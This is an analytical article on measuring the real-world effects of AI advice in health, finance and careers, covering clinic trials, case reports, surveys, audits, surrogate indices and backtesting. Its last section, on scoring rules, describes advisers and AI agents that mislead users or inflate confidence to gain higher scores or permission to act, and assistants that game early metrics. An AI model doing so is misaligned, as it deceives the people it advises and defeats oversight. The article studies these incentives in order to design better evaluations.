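**Missing information.** A reviewer who reads only the clinician's notes can't know what the clinician failed to ask. If the notes leave out a symptom, a plan can fit the notes and still be wrong for the patient. The language model is also given only the notes, so it will tend to make plans fit the notes better without necessarily making them fit the patient. This could have raised the ratings in Kenya, but it explains less in Nigeria, where the academic physicians also had the on-site physician's notes.

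Abaluck and colleagues tested how much the missing details had harmed the advice. They replaced the health worker's description of each patient with the physician's, kept the worker's plan, and asked the model for new recommendations. Its advice on tests improved. Recommendations that agreed with the physician rose from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient, and those that disagreed fell from 0.49 to 0.42. Its advice on prescriptions hardly changed, and it still made more than one recommendation per patient that led away from the physician's plan. Better notes would therefore have solved only a small part of the problem, unless the physician's notes were also missing something important.

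**Better documentation.** Raters can give the same care higher marks when the notes are longer and tidier. At Penda, managers told clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from over a third to 20%. Clinicians can clear some alerts by changing the treatment, and others by adding missing information to the notes. The fall in treatment errors was larger after this feedback began (13%, compared with 4% in the first month), but the difference in the length of the notes was also larger, so the timing is consistent with both better treatment and better documentation.

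Korom and colleagues also had two language models rate the records. The models' ratings showed reductions of 19% and 22% in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. The researchers suggest Goodhart's law as a possible reason, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. A language model is likely to rate notes highly if another model has already helped to correct them.

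Documentation has less influence on some of the trial's other results. Correct use of antibiotics for fever, new diagnoses of high blood pressure, and treatment for it were no more common with AI Consult. Some of these comparisons involved small groups, so the trial could have missed a moderate improvement. However, spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, almost four times the cost of running the model. The researchers did not plan that analysis in advance, but it suggests that the tool changed what clinicians prescribed as well as what they documented.

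**Illnesses that clear up on their own.** Based on Korom and colleagues' figures, reviewers found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without AI Consult, but only 4.3% of patients reached by phone were no better after eight days. Most people with a cold recover whatever the clinician prescribes, so most of these errors can't have made a visible difference in that time.

This limits how much the trial could have found. Even if a treatment error caused every failure, and AI Consult removed 13% of errors of every kind, failures would drop only from 2.0% to about 1.75%. Detecting that drop would take about 46,000 patients per group, or 138,000 in total after allowing for clustering. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, told the US broadcaster NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

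A tool could do better than this if it mainly caught the most dangerous errors. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, described a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast, and she heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. Njeri said she would otherwise have sent him home. Catching a few such cases could matter more than correcting hundreds of cold remedies, but it would barely change a failure rate based on 4,700 patients.

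**The follow-up may have been too short.** Fourteen days is long enough to see whether an infection clears up, but treatment for high blood pressure or diabetes benefits patients over years. A longer trial might have found benefits that this one missed, though there is little reason to expect this for high blood pressure, since clinicians with AI Consult diagnosed and treated no more cases than clinicians without it.

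Patients' later behaviour can also be a misleading measure of whether advice was correct. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients whom reviewers judged to have received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. An evaluator who counted visits to other providers as failures would therefore have scored the inappropriate prescriptions as better. Some patients probably wanted an antibiotic and went looking for one when Penda refused.

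Rare events and illnesses that clear up on their own are enough to explain why Penda's better-rated plans produced no clear difference in patients' outcomes. They can't explain the disagreement in Nigeria, where nobody carried out the plans and both groups of physicians were judging what would happen if someone did. Differences in training, knowledge of the patient and the importance given to long-term risks are more plausible explanations for that disagreement, but the study can't separate their effects.

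### Advice given directly to users

The percentages from these studies don't apply to people who consult an assistant about themselves. AI advice that adds little to a trained worker's plan might improve a layperson's guess much more. It could also do more harm, because a layperson may be less able than Penda's clinicians to recognise and reject bad advice. The physicians on the trial's panel rated 92% of a sample of red-alert replies mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and the other 8% neutral or worse.

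The difficulty of choosing among recommendations probably carries over. Health workers with three years of training followed the better recommendations only slightly more often than the worse ones. Members of the public did no better in Bean and colleagues' trial, where they could hardly pick the right condition from those the model mentioned. An evaluator should therefore assume that users will act on good and bad suggestions in roughly the proportions the assistant gave them, unless a test with that kind of user shows otherwise.

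Users have one advantage over a health worker because they know their own circumstances at first hand. But they may not know which of those circumstances matter, and someone who reads only the conversation can't see what they left out. The Nigerian design offers a way to check whether such omissions affect the ratings. For career advice, a user could write down a plan before talking to the assistant and revise it afterwards. An experienced careers counsellor would interview the user separately and then rate both plans without knowing which came first. A second counsellor would rate them from the conversation alone. If only the second counsellor saw an improvement, the evaluator would know not to rely on transcripts for that kind of advice.

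## Case reports, audits and records of everyday use

Researchers in Nigeria and Kenya decided in advance what to measure and how, but most AI advice reaches people with no researcher watching. Evidence about the effects of that advice comes from patients who turn up in hospital, surveys, outsiders who put questions to assistants, and the organisations that run the assistants.

### The man who replaced salt with bromide

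*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who went to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history, but within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range. As he improved, he told the doctors that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he had bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. He spent three weeks in hospital and recovered.

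The blood test leaves little doubt about the poisoning, but what ChatGPT told him is much less certain because the doctors never saw the conversation. They inferred from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know.

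The doctors suspect that the reply the man read was about some other use of bromide, such as cleaning. If so, it may have been true but still dangerous for someone who planned to eat it. If he had said that he wanted to eat the substitute, recommending bromide was plainly wrong. If he hadn't, the assistant's error was probably that it failed to ask. If it warned him and he ignored the warning, the advice may have been correct on the evidence available. Later retellings leave out this uncertainty. For example, Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* states as fact that the chatbot suggested the swap.

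The case shows that a person can be seriously harmed after consulting an assistant, but not how often this happens. Calculating a rate requires the number of people harmed and the number who received similar advice. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure of more than 230 million people a week using ChatGPT for health and wellness advice. Dividing one case by 230 million wouldn't give a meaningful rate, because doctors publish unusual cases. This man at first reported taking no medicines or supplements, and an odd blood result led the doctors to suspect bromide. Someone who puts off seeing a doctor on an assistant's advice and gets sicker from a common disease is unlikely to be the subject of a case report.

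A case is more useful as a source of test questions. In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (October 2026), Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots, and none repeated the original mistake. This is encouraging but weak evidence. If each chatbot answered once and all four had the same error rate, a rate as high as 53% would still produce four answers without the mistake about one time in twenty.

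### Asking people whether advice harmed them

*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of the research, found far more studies of whether AI replies about health are accurate than of whether they hurt anyone. It found none that established how often harm occurs. Surveys seem to be an easy way to fill this gap.

Uswitch, a British price-comparison company, commissioned a survey of 2,000 UK adults in July 2026. The 837 who had turned to AI for advice were asked whether a chatbot's advice had ever "turned out to be wrong" and created a real problem for them. Of these, 23% said yes, 64% said no and 13% weren't sure. Uswitch's announcement extrapolated this to more than five million Britons "harmed", although the most common problem was embarrassment or upset (30% of those who said yes). About 48 people, a quarter of those who said yes, reported a financial loss,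 and Uswitch scaled this up to 1.3 million people.

Uswitch has a commercial interest in an eye-catching number, but it published the question and the sample, which makes the number's weaknesses easy to see. The main weakness is the word "ever", because it makes the result depend on how often people asked for advice. If every user had asked ten times, 23% would mean roughly one harmful reply in 39, but if they had asked 200 times, it would mean one in 770. The phrase "turned out to be wrong" may also lead people to blame good advice for bad luck, while those who never discovered an error will answer no.

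The survey in King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) suits this purpose better because it let people report benefit as well as harm. Of 866 people who had used AI for health advice, 59% thought it was good for their physical health and about 10% thought it was bad. For mental health, the figures were 53% and 18%. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, reports a survey of more than 5,500 US adults. The survey limited its main questions to people who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, so the answers depended less on memory. In that survey, 11% said AI had recommended something they believed was unsafe, while 22% of users said it had helped them identify a problem earlier.

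Surveys can establish what people did more reliably than whether it was wise. In the King's College London survey, 21% had decided against seeking professional care because of something a chatbot said. In the US survey, 14% had skipped a visit. *Behavioral Dynamics of AI Trust and Health Care Delays Among Adults* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,460 adults in China and found that those who trusted AI more were slightly more likely to report that advice from ChatGPT had made them postpone or cancel care. Some of the people who put off care probably had a minor illness, such as a cold, and avoided an unnecessary visit, but others may have missed something serious. Someone would have to examine them to find out how many belong in each group.

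A comparison between people who followed advice and people who didn't can be weaker evidence than it looks. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Using AI for self-care often leads to harm* (2026) describes a Canadian Medical Association survey of 5,000 people, in which Canadians who followed health advice from AI were five times as likely to experience harms as those who did not. The report doesn't give the two rates, so "five times" could mean 5% against 1% or 50% against 10%. People in poor health may also be more likely both to follow AI advice and to experience harms.

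The wording of the question may have produced the result. CP24's *Doctors warn against dangers of health misinformation from AI sources* (2026) described the harm as an adverse reaction or negative effect "as a result" of the advice, which people who hadn't followed any advice could hardly report. Two months later, CP24's *False online health information prompts doctors to intervene, survey finds* (2026) quoted the association's president as saying that people who follow online advice have five times the risk of "reporting self-harm". "Self-harm" normally means injuring oneself on purpose, which is not what the earlier article described.

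### Audits from outside

An auditor can avoid relying on users' memories by putting the same questions to several assistants. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes an audit of this kind. Researchers asked six chatbots about stem cells as a treatment for autism, Alzheimer's disease and cerebral palsy, with questions such as "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?" They ran 540 queries from five cities and classified the 5,025 links in the replies. Businesses selling treatments accounted for 23.4% of the links:

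| Chatbot | Share of links to for-profit medical providers |
|---|---|
| Llama | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

All six chatbots were asked the same questions, so differences between their users can't explain the spread. The overall figure of 23.4% is less informative because it counts links, so chatbots that give more of them weigh more heavily. The plain average of the six is about 20%, and neither figure reflects how many people use each chatbot.

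The audit also measured only the replies' sources, so someone would have to read the replies to find out what they recommended. A reply could link to a clinic while telling the reader that its treatment is unproven, or cite only journals and still recommend the treatment. The links are still a good reason for concern, because the researchers found that many of the businesses made unsupported claims.

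In an audit published in *BMJ Open*, experts judged five chatbots' answers to 50 prompts. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* gives the main result in its title. According to Medical Brief, the researchers chose prompts that would push the models towards misinformation or unsafe advice. For example, they asked which alternative therapies are better than chemotherapy for cancer, a question that assumes some are.

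Leading questions are a sensible way to look for weaknesses, and real patients do ask them. But the share of bad answers in such an audit isn't the share that users receive. Suppose an assistant answers 50% of leading questions badly and 5% of ordinary ones. If 2% of users' questions are leading, the share of bad answers in everyday use is

0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 5% = 5.9%

An outside auditor rarely knows that 2%. The operator could find out, since it has the questions.

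### Operators' own pilots

GOV.UK Chat answers questions about British government services, such as tax, benefits and visas. The Government Digital Service, which built the tool and ran two public pilots, reports the results in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). In the first pilot, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a website. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in an app over four weeks. Experts and automated graders compared the answers with published government guidance. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90% in the latest.

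The questions came from real users, unlike those in most audits, and the standard is strict because an answer that covers only part of a question can count as inaccurate. However, the assistant answered only 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure applies only to the answers it gave, about 79% of the questions within its scope got an accurate answer.

The agency also says that 73% of app users found the assistant useful and 64% were satisfied. These percentages probably come from the 45 survey responses from the app pilot that it lists among its methods, since 33 and 29 out of 45 round to 73% and 64%. With so few responses, the 73% could be off by about 13 points in either direction by chance alone. The people who responded may also have liked the assistant more, or less, than the other 600 or so users.

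The agency doesn't report what happened later, such as whether users claimed the right benefit or paid the right tax. Checking answers against the guidance is a good test of whether they state the rules correctly, but a weaker test of advice to someone who could claim either of two benefits and wants to know which would leave them better off.

### Estimating the value of advice from past decisions

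Records that do contain results can sometimes show how well a piece of advice would have worked, even if nobody followed it systematically. The idea is to find the occasions when people happened to do what the advice recommends, and to give more weight to those that were unlikely to occur. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting:

estimated value of the advice = (1/n) × Σ m(i) × r(i) / p(i)

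Here *n* is the number of records and r(i) is the result in record *i*. p(i) is the probability that the decision-maker would choose the recorded action in the situation that record describes. m(i) is 1 if the advice recommends that action in that situation and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a restaurant owner can tell from Monday's bookings whether the week will be quiet or busy. She wants to learn what works, so she lets chance decide between offering a discount and advertising. In quiet weeks she rolls a die and discounts on a 1 or a 2. In busy weeks she tosses a coin. An assistant then advises her to discount in quiet weeks and advertise in busy ones. She has never followed that rule, but she has five weeks of records:

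| Week | Bookings | Action | Probability of that action | Profit | Matches the advice | Profit ÷ probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quiet | Discount | 1/3 | $300 | Yes | $900 |
| 2 | Quiet | Advertise | 2/3 | $200 | No | – |
| 3 | Quiet | Advertise | 2/3 | $240 | No | – |
| 4 | Busy | Advertise | 1/2 | $500 | Yes | $1,000 |
| 5 | Busy | Discount | 1/2 | $400 | No | – |

The estimated value of the advice is ($900 + $1,000) / 5, or $380 a week, compared with the $328 she actually averaged. Week 1 counts three times because the die roll results in a discount in only a third of quiet weeks, so week 1 represents three quiet weeks. A plain average of the two matching weeks would be $400, which is too high because it treats busy weeks as half of the total.

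Five records illustrate the calculation but are too few for a reliable estimate. If the discount in week 1 had brought in nothing, the estimate would have dropped to $200. The rarer an action is in the records, the more a single result can change the estimate.

The method works only if the evaluator knows the choice probabilities or can estimate them well. If the owner had kept no note of her rule and the evaluator guessed that she discounted in half of quiet weeks, the estimate would be ($600 + $1,000) / 5, or $320, and the advice would look slightly worse than what she was already doing. The probabilities must also be above zero. If she had never discounted in a quiet week, no weighting of her records could show what would have happened if she had.

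There must also be no hidden reason for the choices that affects the results. Suppose the owner discounted in week 1 because a festival was coming to town, rather than because of a die roll, and the festival alone brought in the extra profit. Discounts in weeks 2 and 3 would then have changed nothing. If advertising in week 5 would have earned the same $500 as in week 4, the advice was really worth ($300 + $200 + $240 + $500 + $500) / 5, or $348. An evaluator who didn't know about the festival would still get $380, and a thousand more weeks of the same kind would not correct the error. Similarly, some people in the UK trial may have both followed GPT-4o's advice and felt better because they were motivated.

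### Why chat logs usually fall short

A chat log contains what the user and the assistant wrote, but the user usually makes the decision after the conversation ends. Nobody knows the probability that a particular user would accept a job in another city, and the log is unlikely to contain every reason for the user's decision. For example, a user who moves may have a sister in that city and never mention her. The log therefore meets neither condition for judging the user's choice.

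The operator can do better by treating the assistant's recommendation as the choice to be studied. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the operator can give the same model the same conversation 100 times and count how often it recommends each action. If the operator has kept everything the model received, including any hidden instructions and stored details about the user, the record contains every input that could have influenced the recommendation. An outsider with only the transcript can't do this. And if the model recommends the same action all 100 times, the log will contain few or no other recommendations to compare it with.

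Even an operator with a complete record of an assistant's advice seldom knows how it turned out. Some users later tell the assistant what happened, but they aren't typical. Suppose 100 people receive the same advice, ten report back, and eight of those say it failed. Without information about the other 90, the failure rate could be anywhere from 8% to 98%.

Where experts consider two recommendations equally defensible, an operator could have the assistant choose between them at random and record the probability of the choice, then ask users months later how things went. This would be a randomised trial, so users would have to agree to take part.

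## Advice whose results come late

Someone who asks an assistant at 35 how to invest a pension won't know how well the advice worked until 65 or later. A randomised trial of that advice would take thirty years, and by then nobody would be using the assistant it tested. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested pension advice from GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o in spring 2024, when both were leading models. Each session took about 20 minutes, yet both models were out of date by the time the results appeared in August 2026. Tax rules, pension rules and fees would also change over thirty years, so even a clear result might not apply to the next person who asks.

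Participants also drop out. If a trial loses 5% of its remaining participants each year, only 21% are left after thirty years, and those who stay may be the people with the steadiest lives. Illnesses, inheritances, divorces and job losses affect participants' savings. Random assignment balances these events between the groups on average, but savings still vary more from person to person as the events accumulate. If every year adds the same amount of independent variation, detecting the same difference in wealth takes 30 times as many people after thirty years as after one.

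### When an early result can replace a late one

Researchers who can't wait often use a stand-in measure, an early result that takes the place of the late one. Cancer researchers use the size of a tumour in place of survival. For a job seeker, having a job after one year might stand in for earnings after ten.

Judging advice by its early results requires more than that early and late results usually go together. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out a stricter condition, that the advice must affect the late result only through the early one. Among people with the same early result and the same starting circumstances, those who received the advice should do no better or worse later than those who didn't.

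Suppose an assistant advises job seekers to take the first job they can get, and a trial compares them with people who receive no advice:

| Situation after one year | Average earnings in year ten | No advice | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job that uses the person's skills | $44,000 | 30% | 14% |
| Any other job | $34,000 | 20% | 56% |
| No job | $30,000 | 50% | 30% |
| Average for the group in year ten | | $35,000 | $34,200 |

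The advice lowers average earnings by $800 a year, but an evaluator who relied on employment after one year would conclude that it raises them by $2,000. At that point, 70% of the advised group have a job, compared with 50% of the others. Older records, from people who never had the advice, show that those with a job after one year go on to earn $40,000 a year on average and those without one $30,000. From these figures, the evaluator would predict average earnings of $37,000 with the advice and $35,000 without it. The prediction is wrong because the advice got more people into work by steering them away from jobs that suited them, and the early measure didn't distinguish between kinds of job.

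A hidden cause can also violate Prentice's condition, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains. Suppose motivated people are better at finding jobs and at keeping them. Advice that gets less motivated people into work will raise early employment, but these people won't keep their jobs as long as the older records predict. The estimate of the late effect will then be too high, even if the advice affects later employment only by helping people find that first job.

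### Combining several early measures

In the example, an evaluator who had recorded the kind of job as well as whether people had one would have predicted the loss. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, turn this idea into a general method:

1. Run a trial of the advice and record several early results for each person, along with their circumstances at the start.
2. Find an older set of records with the same information and the late result. It doesn't matter if these records don't show who received advice.
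3. Use the older records to fit a formula that predicts the late result from the early ones.
4. Apply the formula to everyone in the trial. Each person's predicted late result is their surrogate index.
5. Compare the average index of the advised group with that of the other group.

With the simplest kind of formula, the estimate is

late effect = Σ c(k) × e(k)

where e(k) is the effect of the advice on early measure *k*, and c(k) is the weight that the older records give to that measure.

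The method requires three assumptions. The groups in the trial must be comparable at the start, which random assignment takes care of. The early measures together must meet Prentice's condition. And the link between early and late results must be the same in the trial as in the older records. The last two assumptions can't be checked with the data the method uses, because those data don't include both the treatment and the late result for any one person.

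Athey and colleagues therefore tested the method on a trial whose late results they already had. In the 1980s, California ran a programme called GAIN to help welfare recipients find work. In Riverside County, staff urged people to take any job they could find. The trial there randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a comparison group, and researchers followed both for nine years. Over that time the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points.

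For the test, the researchers set aside the late results from Riverside. They fitted the formula to 13,725 people from GAIN trials in three other counties, ignoring who had been in the programme there. The early measures were employment, earnings and welfare payments in each quarter:

| Quarters of early results | Average effect on employment so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
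| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After a year and a half, the index was within 0.3 points of the nine-year result, while the plain average was almost twice as high as it should have been. The programme's effect faded, and the formula allowed for early jobs often not lasting. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) reports that some companies use a cruder method, multiplying the early effect by a conversion factor. In Riverside the right factor would have been 1.3 after one quarter but 0.55 after six, and nobody could have known either in advance.

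The close match at six quarters shouldn't be taken too literally, because an index that uses all 36 quarters should reproduce the true effect exactly, but it came to 5.8 points. When Athey and colleagues used the late results to check their assumptions, Prentice's condition held up well with six quarters of data, but the third assumption failed. People in Riverside worked about 1.1 points less over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same background and early results, and the gap was too large to be explained by chance. The estimate was probably still close because a shortfall that affects both groups equally cancels out when one average is subtracted from the other.

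Without Prentice's condition, the same six quarters of data would be compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. Athey and colleagues therefore propose building a library of indices that have matched late results in several studies. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) also provides some support from business. Its index matched a company's actual 18-month revenue closely after the first month, while policies chosen on early revenue alone did not detectably beat the existing policy.

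Early measures may stop predicting later results if developers train an assistant to improve those measures. Athey and colleagues give the example of clicks on an advertisement, which stop predicting sales when the advertisement is clickbait. An assistant rewarded for getting people into work within six months could learn to recommend any job at all, and an index based on earlier job seekers would overrate that advice. Improving several early measures without improving the later result is harder, but still possible.

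### Past decisions with known results

Evaluators can avoid the wait by testing an assistant on past decisions whose results are known, which researchers call backtesting. They give the assistant only the facts available at the time, ask what to do, and compare its advice with what happened.

Working with a German savings bank, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, trained a model on past personal loans and tested it on loans it hadn't seen. Given one loan that defaulted and one that was repaid, the model rated the defaulting loan as riskier 71% of the time. The bank's customers then received its advice on ten old loans, and seven of the ten recommendations were right. Coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in six, so the first, larger test is much better evidence.

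This model had only seven facts about each loan, so it couldn't have used the loan's outcome. A language model might use the outcome of a past decision, because its training data covers so much of the past. If asked today what a saver should have bought in January 2020, it could recommend vaccine makers because its training data describes the pandemic. Telling it to ignore later events doesn't solve the problem. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), language models can't reliably identify which information dates from after the decision.

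A better safeguard is to use only decisions made after the model's training data ends. Developers publish a cut-off date, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns that it is only approximate. One version of GPT-4o, with a stated cut-off of October 2023, replied that it had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers told it that its cut-off was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. It may have guessed, since a visit was already under discussion in October. The researchers suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cut-off, or using the model's release date instead.

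Search engines can also leak the outcome, even when results are limited to earlier pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic. A fixed archive of dated documents is safer than a live search.

The choice of test cases can reveal their answers. Suppose an evaluator in 2025 uses a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the evaluator can know the answer in 2025 only if it is no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one collection and 10% in another had answers that could be deduced this way. A collection of career changes taken from magazine profiles would have a similar flaw. Magazines prefer to profile people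 who succeeded, so an assistant that always recommended a change would score well.

A clean test needs a decision made after the model's training cut-off and a result that is already known, so the delay between them can't be longer than the time since the cut-off. A model whose training data ended a year ago can be tested cleanly on one-year results, but not on thirty-year ones. *Generative AI-enhanced Sector-based Investment Portfolio Construction* (2025) tracked the performance of language models' portfolios from January to June 2025 and found that it depended heavily on the period and the industry. Testing more portfolios over the same six months would help only a little, since they would all go through the same market.

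History also shows only how the chosen option turned out, though for investments an evaluator can look up how the alternatives did. *ShiJianBench* (2026) uses five years of records from about 2,000 Chinese funds to calculate how simulated investors would have done with different advisers. But if a teacher became a programmer in 2006, no record shows how well they would have done had they kept teaching.

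### Money, careers and health

Some financial advice can be judged without waiting for the results, because one option is better whatever happens. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30.

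Most questions about pensions involve a trade-off between risk and return, and researchers have to calculate the eventual result from assumptions. King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) describes a study in which 190 professional advisers and nine language models advised the same ten fictional clients. Over 20 years, an investment of £100,000 would grow to an estimated £189,100 under the most cautious AI advice and £230,700 under the average human advice. A typical adviser's fee of 1% a year would reduce the human figure to £190,300, and a fee above 1.03% would reduce it below the AI figure.

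An earlier draft of the study, *Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025), derives returns over 20 years from standard assumptions about financial markets instead of observing them. The whole gap of about £42,000 comes from an assumed difference of roughly one percentage point in yearly returns, so a modest error in that assumption could erase it.

The calculation also assumes that clients follow the advice fully. Choi and colleagues gave 400 South Korean employees either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation for a hypothetical pension. Only about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations showed up in the portfolios people chose. If the same were true of the clients in the King's study, the gap before fees would be closer to £15,000. People who saw the aggressive recommendation took more risk for a higher expected return, with no detectable change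 in return relative to risk.

Simulating a whole lifetime can reveal faults that early measures would miss. Choukhmane and colleagues simulated people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year from the age of 22. Almost all of them had more than $10,000 in savings by 30, so an evaluator who judged the advice by early savings would have rated it highly. But when they lost a job and about half their income, following the advice meant cutting their spending by a similar proportion, although they had savings to draw on. In retirement, following it meant spending their savings more slowly than they should according to economic theory. These results come from a model of the economy, and none of these pension studies observed what real savers ended up with.

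For judging career advice, early measures are more promising than past decisions, but the follow-up has to be long enough. The Kenyan trial of career guidance plans to measure jobs and earnings after six to nine months. With that much follow-up in Riverside, the plain average would have given an effect on employment of 8.7 to 10.4 points, which is too high, and the index would have given 3.3 to 4.2, which is too low. The true effect was 6.4 points. GAIN's participants were welfare recipients in the 1980s, so an evaluator would need different records to predict the results of advising, say, an accountant who wants to become a nurse.

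The late results of health advice are easier to estimate because long trials have already measured the late effects of many treatments. An evaluator can test whether the advice gets people to take up a treatment, then use those trials to estimate the late effect. Suppose advice raises the share of people who take blood pressure tablets by 10 percentage points, and earlier trials show that the tablets prevent one stroke for every 50 people over ten years. The advice should then prevent about two strokes per 1,000 people advised. The 14-day follow-up in the Kenyan clinics could not have detected this. The estimate still depends on Prentice's condition, and it will be too high if people who start the tablets on an assistant's advice stop sooner than the trial patients did.

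## Scoring an adviser when only the chosen action is tested

Evaluators can also look for a score that an adviser maximizes by giving honest, good advice. Economists and computer scientists developed this approach for paid experts. It matters for AI assistants too, because developers train them to earn high scores, so a badly designed score can teach them to give bad advice.

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an adviser who knows more than the user, recommends an action, and predicts what will happen if the user takes it. The user takes it and sees one outcome. A formula called a decision scoring rule then calculates the adviser's score from the prediction and the outcome. The score can't depend on what the other actions would have led to, because nobody observes those outcomes.

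### Why accuracy alone rewards bad advice

A forecaster who has no influence on the outcome is easy to score. A scoring rule is proper if no other report has a higher expected score than the forecaster's true beliefs, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, point out that a flat payment of $5 for any report is proper but gives the forecaster no reason to be accurate.

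The best-known strictly proper rule is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. In the version where higher is better,

score = 2 × p(o) − Σ p(k)²

Here p(o) is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that happened, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes *k*. In the licensing exam example, 70% of students on course A pass. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.82 if the student passes and 0.02 if she fails, for an average of 0.58. One who says 90% scores 0.98 if she passes and −0.62 if she fails, for an average of 0.50.

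But an adviser also influences which course the student takes. An honest forecaster's expected score equals the sum of the squared probabilities, so it rises as the outcome becomes more certain. If a third course has a pass rate of only 10%, an adviser who recommends it and honestly predicts a 90% chance of failure has an expected score of 0.82, compared with 0.58 for recommending course A.

Oesterheld and Conitzer give a starker example. The best action leads to one of four outcomes with equal probability, so an honest prediction scores 2/4 − 4/16, or 0.25. Another action is certain to end badly, so an honest prediction scores 2 − 1, or 1. The adviser therefore scores four times as high for recommending the bad action, even though its prediction is honest in both cases.

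An adviser that predicts the result of every action and leaves the choice to the user can still expect a better score by lying. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) retells an example by the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. One action has a 50% chance of the result the user wants and another has 25%. The score is the logarithm of the probability the adviser gave to what happened. If the adviser is honest, the user takes the first action and the expected score is −0.69. If the adviser falsely gives the first action a 20% chance, the user takes the second, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56.

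Suppose the user always takes the action that looks best. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if a scoring rule treats all outcomes alike, regardless of which one the user wants, it cannot ensure that a single adviser both leads the user to the best action and predicts its result honestly.

An adviser may also steer the user towards an action in order to be proved right about it. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a company is choosing between solar and wind energy. Current forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind 2/5. An adviser knows that solar's true chance is only 1/3 and agrees with the forecast for wind. The company scores the adviser by how much its prediction for the chosen investment improves on the current one. If the adviser is honest, the company picks wind and the adviser scores zero, because its prediction for wind matches the current forecast.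 If the adviser claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, and the adviser's expected score is 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) describes the same conflict in AI agents whose reported confidence determines whether they may act. The accuracy score rewards an honest report, but the agent also gains from getting permission to act.

### A share in the user's success

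Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if a scoring rule gives an adviser an incentive to recommend the action it thinks best, the rule can strictly reward honesty only about that action's expected utility. Suppose one action is certain to be worth 50 to the user, and another is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. If the adviser expected a higher score for recommending the certain action, it would also expect a higher score for recommending some action certain to be worth slightly less than 50. It would then recommend that action over the gamble, even though the gamble has higher expected utility. The first two actions must therefore give the adviser the same expected score, so the rule cannot give it extra reward for describing the risk accurately.

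A user who wants to know the chance of disaster as well as the average result can't use such a rule to reward an honest answer. The exam avoids this limitation because it has only two outcomes, so the expected utility also gives the probability of passing.

The simplest rule that keeps the recommendation honest gives the adviser a fixed share in the user's success, such as a percentage of a company's profit. The adviser then wants what the user wants, but has no reason to predict the result accurately. To reward the prediction too, the user can sell shares at a rising price. When utility is never negative, one such rule is

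score = m × u − m²/2

where *m* is the expected utility that the adviser reports and *u* is the utility that the user actually gets. In effect, the adviser buys *m* shares. The price starts at zero and rises to *m*, so the total cost is m²/2. The adviser gains by buying until the price equals what it believes a share is worth, and the price at which it stops reveals that belief.

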